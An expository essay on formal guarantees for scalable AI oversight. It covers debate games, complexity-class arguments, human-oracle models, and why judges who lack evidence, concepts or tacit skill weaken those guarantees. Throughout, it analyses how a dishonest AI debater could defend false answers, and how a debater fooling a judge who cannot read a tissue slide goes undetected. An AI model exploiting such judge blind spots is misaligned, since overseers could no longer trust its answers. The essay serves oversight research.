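# Computational gaps and knowledge gaps in formal guarantees for AI oversight

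## How a weak judge can check a stronger reasoner

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people could not do, or even evaluate, unaided. Developers need it because in many training methods a person scores the system's outputs, and training then shifts the system toward outputs that score well. This works only as far as the person can tell good work from bad, and someone supervising a program that coordinates a large set of industrial robots may not be able to. In a common proposal, one AI system points out flaws in another's work and a person judges the exchange, much as a jury decides between expert witnesses.

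Some of these proposals come with mathematical guarantees that, under stated assumptions, a judge can reach correct answers to questions far too hard for it to answer alone. The judge is the human, or the model standing in for one, whose verdict decides the outcome of the procedure. In nearly all the theorems, the judge is limited only in time and working memory. Real judges also lack observations, concepts and trained perceptual skills, and it is much less clear that the guarantees apply to them.

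### Three classes of problem

The guarantees rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts the tasks people might want an AI system to do by whether a person can perform or check them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and the system can learn these by imitation. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as making a robot with unfamiliar controls do a backflip, but can recognise when a machine gets them right. In still harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to notice. The paper compares these levels to complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

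The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One example is deciding whether a number is prime.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

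PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below an enormous bound. The computer can check the numbers one at a time, keeping a running total and erasing everything else, so it needs little memory even if the count would take longer than the age of the universe.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, since a machine can try candidate solutions one at a time, reusing the same memory. As of December 2026, nobody has proved that any two of the three classes differ, so all three could be the same, though specialists strongly doubt it. Fortnow has long believed that P and NP differ, and another complexity theorist, Aaronson, put his confidence that they do at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

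Aaronson had lowered his figure from 97% to 95% that autumn, after AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas. The new algorithm still takes much more than polynomial time, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains why it does not speed up NP problems in general. Aaronson raised his figure to 96% in November, when the two companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow judged that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. Separating P from PSPACE ought to be easier, because any proof that P ≠ NP would also separate them. Williams (2025) improved on a 50-year-old bound in *Simulating Time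 With Square-Root Space*, but claimed only "a little progress" on that problem.

### The debate game

Debate, as Irving and colleagues defined it, is a game for two AI agents and a judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The debates are used to train the agents, and after training a user can take an agent's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

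Their example is a question about where to go on vacation, debated by two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of argument rather than listing beaches, prices and temperatures, and an agent that abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered Bali with "no, Hawaii", Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

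This is why a debate can be short even when the full reasons for an answer are not. The full reasons form a tree, in which each point branches into every possible objection and each objection into every possible reply, and the tree is too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through it. If two strong opponents chose that path, each looking for the other's weakest point, the outcome is evidence about the branches they didn't explore.

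All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They treat the claim as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their support for it comes from complexity theory, apart from a small experiment with images of handwritten digits.

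### Why optimal debate reaches PSPACE

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time and returns true or false. The agents may have unlimited computing power. What the two agents can establish before H depends on how many statements they can make.

With no statements at all, H has to answer the question alone, which gives the class P. If one agent may offer a single statement *x*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* that H accepts. That is NP, where *x* might be the list of 300 friends. If Bob may answer with a statement *y*, Alice wins only when there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H still accepts. Her statement has to survive every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and a long debate corresponds to the formula

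$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\;\forall x_3 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

where *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The 2018 theorem covers debates whose number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play solves the problem.

The proof takes one step, because a textbook result shows how to rewrite any PSPACE question as a formula of this alternating kind. The rewriting itself works like a debate. A machine with a polynomial amount of memory has at most exponentially many memory states, so if it halts, it does so within $2^m$ steps, for some *m* that is polynomial in the length of the input. Alice claims that the machine answers "yes". She has to state exactly what its memory contains at the halfway point, which is the "there is" move. Bob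 then picks either half of the run for her to defend, so her claim has to hold for every choice he could make. She states the midpoint of that half, he chooses again, and after *m* rounds they are arguing about one step of the computation, which H checks against the machine's rules. If the machine does answer "yes", Alice can state the true midpoints and defend whichever half Bob picks. If it does not, any midpoint she states leaves at least one half false, and Bob can pick a false half.

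A debate of this type cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a machine could explore the whole game branch by branch while reusing its memory. The theorem therefore shows exactly which questions debate can settle, and it would hold even if P equaled PSPACE. But it would then be of little use, because a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer all of these questions without debaters. The advantage of debate over judging alone therefore depends on separations between complexity classes that nearly everyone in the field expects but nobody has proved.

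Irving and colleagues also describe the complexity results as only analogies, since no practical learning system will play optimally across all of PSPACE. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that no theory guarantees that agents trained against each other will reach optimal play or correct statements.

### Counting primes before a judge who can test one

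The paper's example is counting primes, which we can illustrate with small numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, of which 97 are at most 512 and 75 are larger. Suppose Alice claims the total is 173.

The judge asks Alice how many primes lie in the lower half. She cannot give true counts for both halves, because 97 and 75 add up to 172, one less than she claimed. Suppose she correctly reports 97 for the lower half, which commits her to 76 for the upper half. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice then has to split that range in two, and again at least one of her counts must be wrong. If she puts the extra prime in the upper part every time except the last, the dispute runs as follows.

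| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769–1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 897–1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 961–1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 993–1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 1,009–1,024 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 1,017–1,024 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1,021–1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,023–1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 1,023 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 341, and awards the debate to Bob. Alice could have moved the error to another number but could not have removed it, because at every stage the judge checks that her counts for the two halves add up to the total she is defending. If she had said 172 at the start and counted truthfully from then on, Bob would have ended at a number she had classified correctly, whichever halves he disputed.

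Doubling the range adds only one halving to the judge's work. For all the numbers up to $2^{300}$, the debate takes 300 halvings, some addition and subtraction, and one primality test, whereas the fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of in 2018 would have needed roughly $2^{150}$ steps. The debaters do the hard work. Bob in particular has to know which half contains the error, which he can work out because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power.

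### A novice at the Go board

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the higher score at the end wins. When AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, proposes a move in a difficult position, a much weaker player can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can respond with its own move, the first copy can reply, and so on to the end of the game. A novice who knows only the rules can then check that each move was legal and count the score.

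If both sides play perfectly, the result proves who was winning in the original position. When the players are very strong but imperfect, one game is only evidence, much as an amateur who watches two professionals play once can make a fair guess about which is better. Such evidence has been enough for training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a later theoretical paper, observes that no human player could tell AlphaZero what move to make next, but that it still surpassed human level through self-play because a computer can easily verify who won.

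### Completeness and soundness

Theorists divide the guarantee of such a procedure into two parts. Completeness means that an honest AI with a correct answer can win, and soundness means that a dishonest AI with a wrong answer cannot reliably win. In the prime-counting debate, completeness means that Alice can defend 172 against anything Bob tries, and soundness means that Bob can always defeat 173.

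A procedure can have either property without the other. A judge who rejects every claim never believes a liar but never believes an honest agent either, while a judge who accepts every claim believes both. When the judge's verdict involves chance, both guarantees become probabilistic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets the first agent's payoff to the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the second agent's to the probability that the judge does not. The first agent must have a strategy that keeps the probability of acceptance high when the claim is true, whatever its opponent does, and the second must have one that keeps it low when the claim is false.

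These definitions require only that a good strategy exist, and training might produce a different one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore uses a stricter test, under which a protocol succeeds only if the answering agent answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game.

### What the judge already knows

The prime-counting debate and the game of Go both rely on decomposition, which means splitting a claim into smaller claims whose truth settles the larger one. The splitting ends in leaf questions, which the judge has to answer directly, such as whether 1,023 is prime, whether a stone may go on this point, or which side has more points. In both examples the judge understands every leaf question and can answer it correctly, but lacks the time to work through the whole tree of claims.

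In the 2018 theorem, the judge gets every leaf right by construction. The theorem is that a suitable judge exists for each problem in PSPACE, so the mathematician can choose an algorithm H that judges every leaf correctly. Later theorems replace H with a human oracle, a black box that stands for human judgement, and the mathematician can't choose what a human knows.

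## How the theorems represent the human judge

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (posted in 2023 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replace the algorithm H with a human oracle, since we can ask a person questions even though we can't write out their judgement as an algorithm.

The oracle also lets them count the questions that people have to answer. This count matters because a million extra computer steps cost very little, while a million questions to lawyers would be very expensive. Their motivating case is a language model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Deciding what a passage means takes human judgement, so a developer would need experts to read all of a draft to grade it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*,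 a companion post to the paper, adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who wrote laws that gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for these laws did not know how much power they were giving him.

### A program that can ask a person

An oracle machine is a step-by-step program with one extra ability: it can write down a question and receive the answer in a single step. The answers come from the oracle, which is formally a function

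$$\mathcal{O}:\{0,1\}^l\to\{0,1\}$$

A question is a string of *l* bits, and the answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. $M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)$ is the output of the program *M* on input *x* when $\mathcal{O}$ answers its questions.

In the application to AI, *M* is a set of instructions in ordinary language and $\mathcal{O}$ is the human oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also let $\mathcal{O}$ represent other outside sources, such as search results, camera images, sensor readings and the output of other software.

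In their worked example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final-exam performance after at least six weeks. The next steps are to combine the results with a standard statistical model and look for the sources of disagreement between studies. The plan is *M* and the existing literature is *x*. Much of the work is clerical, but deciding whether a study has a "clear" flaw takes judgement, so *M* queries the oracle at that step.

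The AI systems in the model can also consult the oracle. In practice, they predict what a person would answer, using what they learned about people in training. Only the judge's questions go to actual people, so only those count towards the human effort required. The judge now consists of a fixed routine, which reads the debate and applies the rules, and the human oracle, which answers a question when the rules require it.

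### One transcript and one disputed step

In the basic protocol, Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including the answer she expects a human to give wherever the plan calls for human judgement. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If the step is routine work, the judge checks it against the instructions. If it is a prediction of human judgement, the judge asks a human. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise Alice's answer stands.

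Suppose the true output is yes and Alice has followed the plan. Then every step is right, and Bob has no mistake to point to. Now suppose the true output is no, but Alice's transcript ends in yes. A transcript without a wrong step always ends in the true output, so hers must contain a wrong step. Bob can find one by running the plan himself and comparing the two transcripts. The first step where they differ is Alice's mistake, because everything before it agrees.

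If the plan takes *T* steps, the honest AI must do work of order *T* log *T*, which is hardly more than running the plan. Unlimited computing power does not help a dishonest opponent. The judge asks the human at most one question, whether the review involves ten judgement calls or ten thousand, and its own running time grows only with *l* log *T*. The word "doubly" in the paper's title means that both the honest AI and the judge are efficient. In the 2018 theorem only the judge was efficient, since an honest debater might need exponentially many steps.

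The protocol relies on cross-examination, an addition to debate that Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020. The judge may read selected parts of a long transcript, and anyone may question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. Alice therefore can't adjust her account of one step to fit what Bob has said about another. A developer can easily arrange this with a language model by running it again with the earlier messages removed. Without cross-examination, the protocol can use the halving method that settles a dispute about a prime count. This method also needs only a fixed number of human answers, but the judge's running time grows with the memory that the plan uses.

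People often disagree, so the paper also covers an oracle that gives each answer with some probability. Alice must now state the probability that a human would say yes. In the caffeine review, she might leave out a study and claim there is a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge sends the question to a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise, Bob wins. Under this protocol, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability.

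The version with probabilities needs one more assumption, because small errors in many steps can add up. The plan must be stable, meaning that if no answer's probability moves by more than some small amount δ, the probability of the final output moves by less than *K*δ for a fixed number *K*. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of *K* and does not depend on the length of the plan. But the formula in the published protocol has such large constants that even when *K* is 1, it requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Researchers seldom try to keep constants small in proofs of this kind, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

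### Why a useful theorem has to survive a black box

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, complexity theorists knew that a weak judge can check the answers of a single, much stronger reasoner. Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that a polynomial-time judge who asks randomly chosen questions can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem with the help of one untrusted prover. The PCP theorem gives a way to rewrite a solution to an NP problem so that a judge can test it by reading just three randomly chosen bits. If these theorems covered human judgement, oversight would not need a second debater.

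The theorems do not represent the human judge, because their proofs use a method that does not work for questions to a person. The proof of IP = PSPACE turns a logical formula into a polynomial. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions give the usual truth values when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but *x* and *y* can also take other values, such as 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim about the whole formula will almost certainly fail at a point chosen at random from a large range. If the formula contains a question to a person, however, the judge needs to know how that person would reply if one letter of the question were replaced by the number 17. The person has no reply to that, so the prover could make one up and the judge would have nothing to compare it with.

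The PCP theorem fails for a related reason. Its encoding spreads any mistake in a solution over the whole text, so checking a few random bits reveals it. A wrong report of a black box's answer does not spread this way, because the only way to check the report is to repeat the query.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that this failure is typical. IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, meaning that if the oracle's answers were fixed by tossing coins, the two classes would differ with probability one. They showed that a single prover fails even on claims that something does not exist, for example that a contract of a million clauses contains none that a certain lawyer would object to. One AI system can only assert this, and a judge who wanted to be sure would have to show the lawyer every clause. If a second system joins the debate, the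 judge needs to ask the lawyer about only one clause, because an opponent who knows of a bad clause will name it.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties gain access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. The 2018 debate theorem relativises because its proof uses only the alternation of moves and does not depend on how the judge reaches the final verdict. The theorem therefore still holds if the judge consults a person. In a 2025 statement quoted in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The argument is that researchers can question people but cannot rewrite a person as a formula. If the judge is a program with known code, researchers can still use the older methods. Relativising is only a minimum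 requirement, since a theorem can relativise and still make false assumptions about the judge.

### Proofs with a single AI

Debate depends on one of the two AI systems being truthful and capable enough to match the other. Chen and colleagues consider this a risky assumption and ask what a judge can do with one untrusted system. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, had already ruled out a general solution. They showed that no proof that takes much less work to check than the computation itself can cover every computation that consults a random oracle, even if the judge may ask questions and a dishonest system has limited computing power. Some computations depend on every answer the oracle gives, so the judge has to check them all.

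Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their most efficient protocol for such computations, the AI runs the whole computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to the list. The AI then proves, by a standard technique, that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and asks the oracle those questions.

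If the claimed output is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. The chance that the random sample misses all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 0.14$$

and further rounds make it smaller. When ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. Chen and colleagues find the restriction natural for human judgement. People make mistakes, they argue, so an output that a few changed answers could overturn would not mean much anyway. They suggest that developers could make a task robust by rewording each question or by asking several people and taking the majority.

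A second result covers oracles that behave like a polynomial of low degree, for which one question to the oracle is enough. A database can have this form, because a formula can extend it to the in-between values that the algebra needs. A person can't answer at those values, so the result does not extend to human judgement.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made the approach more efficient by letting the judge rewind the AI. Because the AI is software, the judge can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. The AI can't tailor its answers to one another because it doesn't remember the other questions. The proof then needs no cryptography and holds against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power, as long as the AI has no outside storage that survives the rewind.

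They tested the method with an oracle that is often wrong, a classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit and names the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation queried the classifier on up to 67 million such views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 queries at every size of computation tested. As Guan and colleagues point out, a judge could have estimated this majority by sampling views without any AI help, so the test shows that the protocol runs but is weak evidence about realistic tasks.

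Their choice of images also matters. They used 50 images, all of which met the condition that the classifier's majority favoured the right digit. If they had included an image on which a large majority of views favoured the wrong digit, an AI could have proved that result to the judge just as easily, because the protocol certifies how the classifier votes.

In both papers, the judge has a full description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to run it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where people cannot write this description because they do not know how to do the task.

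### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) instead count how many bits of the input and the debate the judge has to look at. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that suffices.

Any problem of fixed size can be written as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. To settle the dispute, the judge reads Bob's message, Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so 43 bits are enough for a trillion gates.

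Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine this trick with the 2018 theorem. They show that if a debate of the 2018 kind can settle a problem, so can a debate whose judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They also prove the converse, provided the judge gets some fixed extra help for each input length. No protocol can do much better, because a judge needs at least log₂ *n* bits whenever the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. For an input of a million bits, that minimum is about 20, which is the paper's figure for how much human work oversight requires.

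The 20 readings are very easy. The judge in this model is a deterministic machine that reads one bit at a time and then looks up the result in the table for an "and" or an "or". It never has to decide whether a study is flawed or a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list adding a human oracle as an open problem, so their count does not yet include such questions.

### Correct according to the judge

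The theorems with an oracle all concern $M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)$, the output the instructions $M$ would produce on input $x$ if this particular judge $\mathcal{O}$ answered every question in them. An answer counts as correct if it matches that output, however many questions the judge would have to answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise says that training should give the AI systems the incentives they would face if the supply of human judgement were unlimited.

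For some questions, the judge's answers make the claim true or false, so a guarantee based on those answers is all anyone could ask for. A client checking whether a draft contract gives her the terms she wants is the authority on what she wants, and a person who asked for help is the authority on whether the reply was helpful. In the contract case, debate reaches the conclusion the client would have reached after going through every clause, but needs only one answer from her. This still idealises the client, who may answer in haste or change her mind halfway through, because the oracle in the deterministic theorem is a fixed function that gives the same answer to the same question every time, whatever came before.

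Whether a compound is toxic does not depend on what anybody thinks. For questions like this, an overseer needs two equations to hold:

$$\text{verdict of the debate}=M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=\text{the truth}$$

Given optimal play in the debate, the theorem proves that the AI carries out the plan as the human judge would have wanted. No theorem in this family proves that the plan then gives the right answer, which is a premise about both the judge and the plan. In the caffeine review, the raters could be right about every study they see, and the plan could still give the wrong answer if researchers had left their disappointing trials unpublished.

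An overseer can change what "correct" means by choosing a different oracle. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask how a judge could check an AI's output without seeing the confidential data behind it. In one of their two examples, an AI system drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and the oracle is an occupational physician's judgement. In the other, an AI system designs a drug molecule, and the oracle is a laboratory test, such as a toxicity test. The mathematics treats both oracles as functions that answer queries. But with the laboratory test as oracle, the theorem certifies what the test would show, which for a claim about toxicity is usually much closer to the truth than a reader's opinion of the AI's report.

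Chiesa and colleagues also describe a third way to check a computation, which needs neither an honest opponent nor robustness. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, and a single AI system uses the signed answers to prove its result. The judge has to trust whoever holds the signing key. A signature shows that an answer came from the physician or the laboratory, but the answer can still be wrong.

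### Where a missing skill enters

Suppose a plan for assessing a compound includes the question of whether a tissue slide shows damage. The slide does show damage, which a trained pathologist would recognise at once and both AI systems can see, but this judge cannot. Alice argues that the compound is safe and predicts that the judge will answer "no damage". Bob points to that step. The judge looks at the slide and answers "no damage". Alice therefore wins even though the compound is toxic, and every condition of the theorem is met.

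In the version with probabilities, suppose a group of raters can't read the slide and guess, so half of them answer yes. The oracle's true probability is then 1/2, and an honest Alice has to write 1/2. If she writes 0.95 because she can see the damage, Bob disputes the step, the raters split evenly, and she loses. Training on this game would reward a model for predicting the raters' answers, even when it could have read the slide itself.

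The theorems do tolerate some error, though of a different kind. The stability condition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* limits the damage if the judge is slightly off on every question. A judge without the pathologist's skill may be right about nearly everything and completely wrong about slides. The bound depends on the largest error on any question, so it guarantees nothing in that case. Robustness fits this case better, because if the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of the questions that a robust computation asks, the output is the same as with a faultless judge. But a missing skill affects every question that calls for it, and an assessment of tissue damage may consist largely of questions about slides. Asking several people won't help if none of them has the training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong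 about some subset of questions.

A judge might also be unable to answer. The formalism can't represent this, because the oracle is a function that returns 0 or 1 for every string of the right length. A person who can't tell must still say yes or no, and the protocol treats the reply like any other. The companion post adds "I don't know" as a possible answer in an extended model, which also gives the AI systems a second oracle for what they know and the human does not. That model assumes that a program can break down every answer from the second oracle into steps that a human can judge.

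## Computation, evidence, concepts and tacit skill: four things a judge can lack

The judge who saw no damage on the tissue slide had the slide, time to study it and a plainly worded question, but lacked a pathologist's training. Another judge might have the training but not the slide, or have both but only ten seconds to look. These shortcomings have different remedies, so the simplest way to sort them is by remedy.

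### What would close each gap

A judge has a computational gap if all they lack to settle the question is enough time and working memory. Suppose a company says its ten thousand expense claims for the year add up to $4,316,209. Anyone who can add could check the figure from the receipts, though it might take a week. The debate theorems described so far are about judges in this position.

An evidence gap means the judge lacks data or observations that would settle the question. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's blood group by thinking for longer, because someone has to test the blood.

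A judge with a concept gap lacks a concept needed to understand the claim or the reasons for it. For example, a judge who doesn't know what "commute" means in mathematics can't understand the claim "Quarter turns of a cube do not always commute". It takes only one sentence to explain that two operations commute if their order makes no difference. The judge can then check the claim by tipping a die forwards and rolling it to the right, then repeating the test with the two moves in the opposite order and comparing the results, which differ. Other concepts take much longer to explain, and some may have no definition in terms the judge already knows.

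In a tacit gap, the judge lacks a skill of recognition or judgement that people who have it cannot put into words. Parents of identical twins can usually tell which child is in a photograph, often without being able to say how. A stranger can understand the question, study the photograph for hours and still have to guess. Practice closes the gap, so after a few weeks with the twins the stranger can probably tell them apart too.

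Each label applies to a particular judge, question and set of resources, and it can change when the resources do. For example, a stranger with an ink pad and a set of reference prints can tell identical twins apart without practice, because their fingerprints differ.

### Questions with more than one route to the answer

A chess grandmaster glances at a position and says that White is winning. An amateur looking at the same board knows all the rules but can't see this. The grandmaster can give some reasons, such as a badly placed bishop, but the verdict usually comes first and draws on thousands of earlier games, so the gap between them is tacit. It is also computational, because chess is finite and the amateur could settle the question by searching every line of play, though no person could finish that search. The amateur can also let two strong programs play the position out, as the novice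 at the Go board did.

Suppose a judge with red–green colour blindness has to decide whether an electrician has connected the red wire. Practice does not help, because the judge's eyes do not register the difference. A spectrometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, solves the problem, so the judge lacked a measurement rather than a perceptual skill. The reading is not always enough, because two paints with different spectra can look identical to most people. To predict whether customers will see a match, the judge also needs a table of how the normal eye responds to each wavelength, and colour scientists have had a standard one since 1931. But the judge cannot use either the instrument or the table to determine which of two reds would look better in a dining room.

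Radiology involves all four gaps. In a 1975 experiment, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists a set of chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each, too briefly for the eye to search the film. The radiologists still picked out 70% of the abnormal ones, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time. So even experts gain from more time. An untrained judge would gain much less from it, and a definition wouldn't help much either. A person can understand that "consolidation" means fluid or some other material has replaced the air in part of the lung, and still fail to see it on the film. However, a further scan or a biopsy could settle many disputed cases for a judge who never learns to read an X-ray.

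The radiologist has what psychologists call perceptual expertise, and the judge does not. Tanaka and Philibert (2022) propose that experts recognise objects in their own field at a more specific level than novices do. A birdwatcher, for example, sees a marsh tit where most people see a small brown bird. Tanaka and Philibert attribute this difference to training and experience, which change the brain as well as performance.

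### How much chick sexers can say

Philosophers and psychologists both use chick sexing as a standard example of a skill that its holders cannot explain. Egg producers want to separate males from females on the day they hatch, before spending money on feed, but a rooster's comb takes about a month to appear. A professional sexer gently squeezes open the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Sexers report that the best of them sort around 960 birds an hour with more than 99% accuracy. Hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by the number of birds sorted correctly.

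In Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), sexers report that they often have no idea how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of the skill someone could put into words. Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between males and females in a published set of photographs, without success. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important region in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump is convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the professionals could state part of what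 they knew. But none of those interviewed recalled seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on one sheet of paper, which took about a minute to read, and gave it to people who had never sexed a chick. The novices' accuracy on 18 photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%, while a comparison group that took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same photographs. After reading the sheet, the novices also made mistakes more like the professionals', and the correlation between which photographs the two groups found hard rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

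A minute's reading did not turn novices into professionals. The photographs came from an article about rare and difficult types, and in some of them the printing made a hollow look like a bulge. A sexer with a live chick can also press on the bump and watch its shape change. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals scored 84%, still far below their accuracy at work. The sheet also didn't teach anyone to handle a chick. The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy in two or three months, then needed between two and six years to reach their best. Several said they spent the extra time learning all the "types". One put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise rare types by contours peculiar to each, and that an illustrated album would speed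 up the learning. If so, a long catalogue would cover most of the chicks that a one-sentence rule for the common types misses.

Horsey concludes more broadly that experts of this type rely on separate cues that introspection does not reveal. His best evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked whether a word on a screen named a flower, people often accepted "rows", which suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing, even though most people feel that they recognise a familiar word as a whole. Aircraft spotting is a closer match to chick sexing. When Britain began to train spotters in 1940, the enthusiasts who could already identify planes could not say how they did it, so instructors had to find a method by trial and error. Soldiers now learn specific features to look for. Extending the conclusion from reading to chicks and aeroplanes is an argument by analogy,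 but Biederman and Shiffrar's result supports it for at least one skill that its practitioners had described as intuition.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The novices could use the instruction sheet because they could already recognize a round shape. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this kind of dependence in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) to build a general argument against the view that acting intelligently consists in consulting truths and then applying them.

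Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all on demand but might still play badly. A defender of the view that skill is knowledge of truths could answer that the opponent would play well if he considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replies that picking the right maxim, and seeing how it fits the position, takes intelligence too. If that intelligence were also knowledge of a truth, the opponent would need intelligence to apply that truth, and so on without end.

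A second example, which Ryle takes from Lewis Carroll, is closer to what happens in a debate. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this statement and adds it to the premises, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Another statement of the same type won't help. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference is an ability to move from some facts to others, and that no collection of extra facts can replace it.

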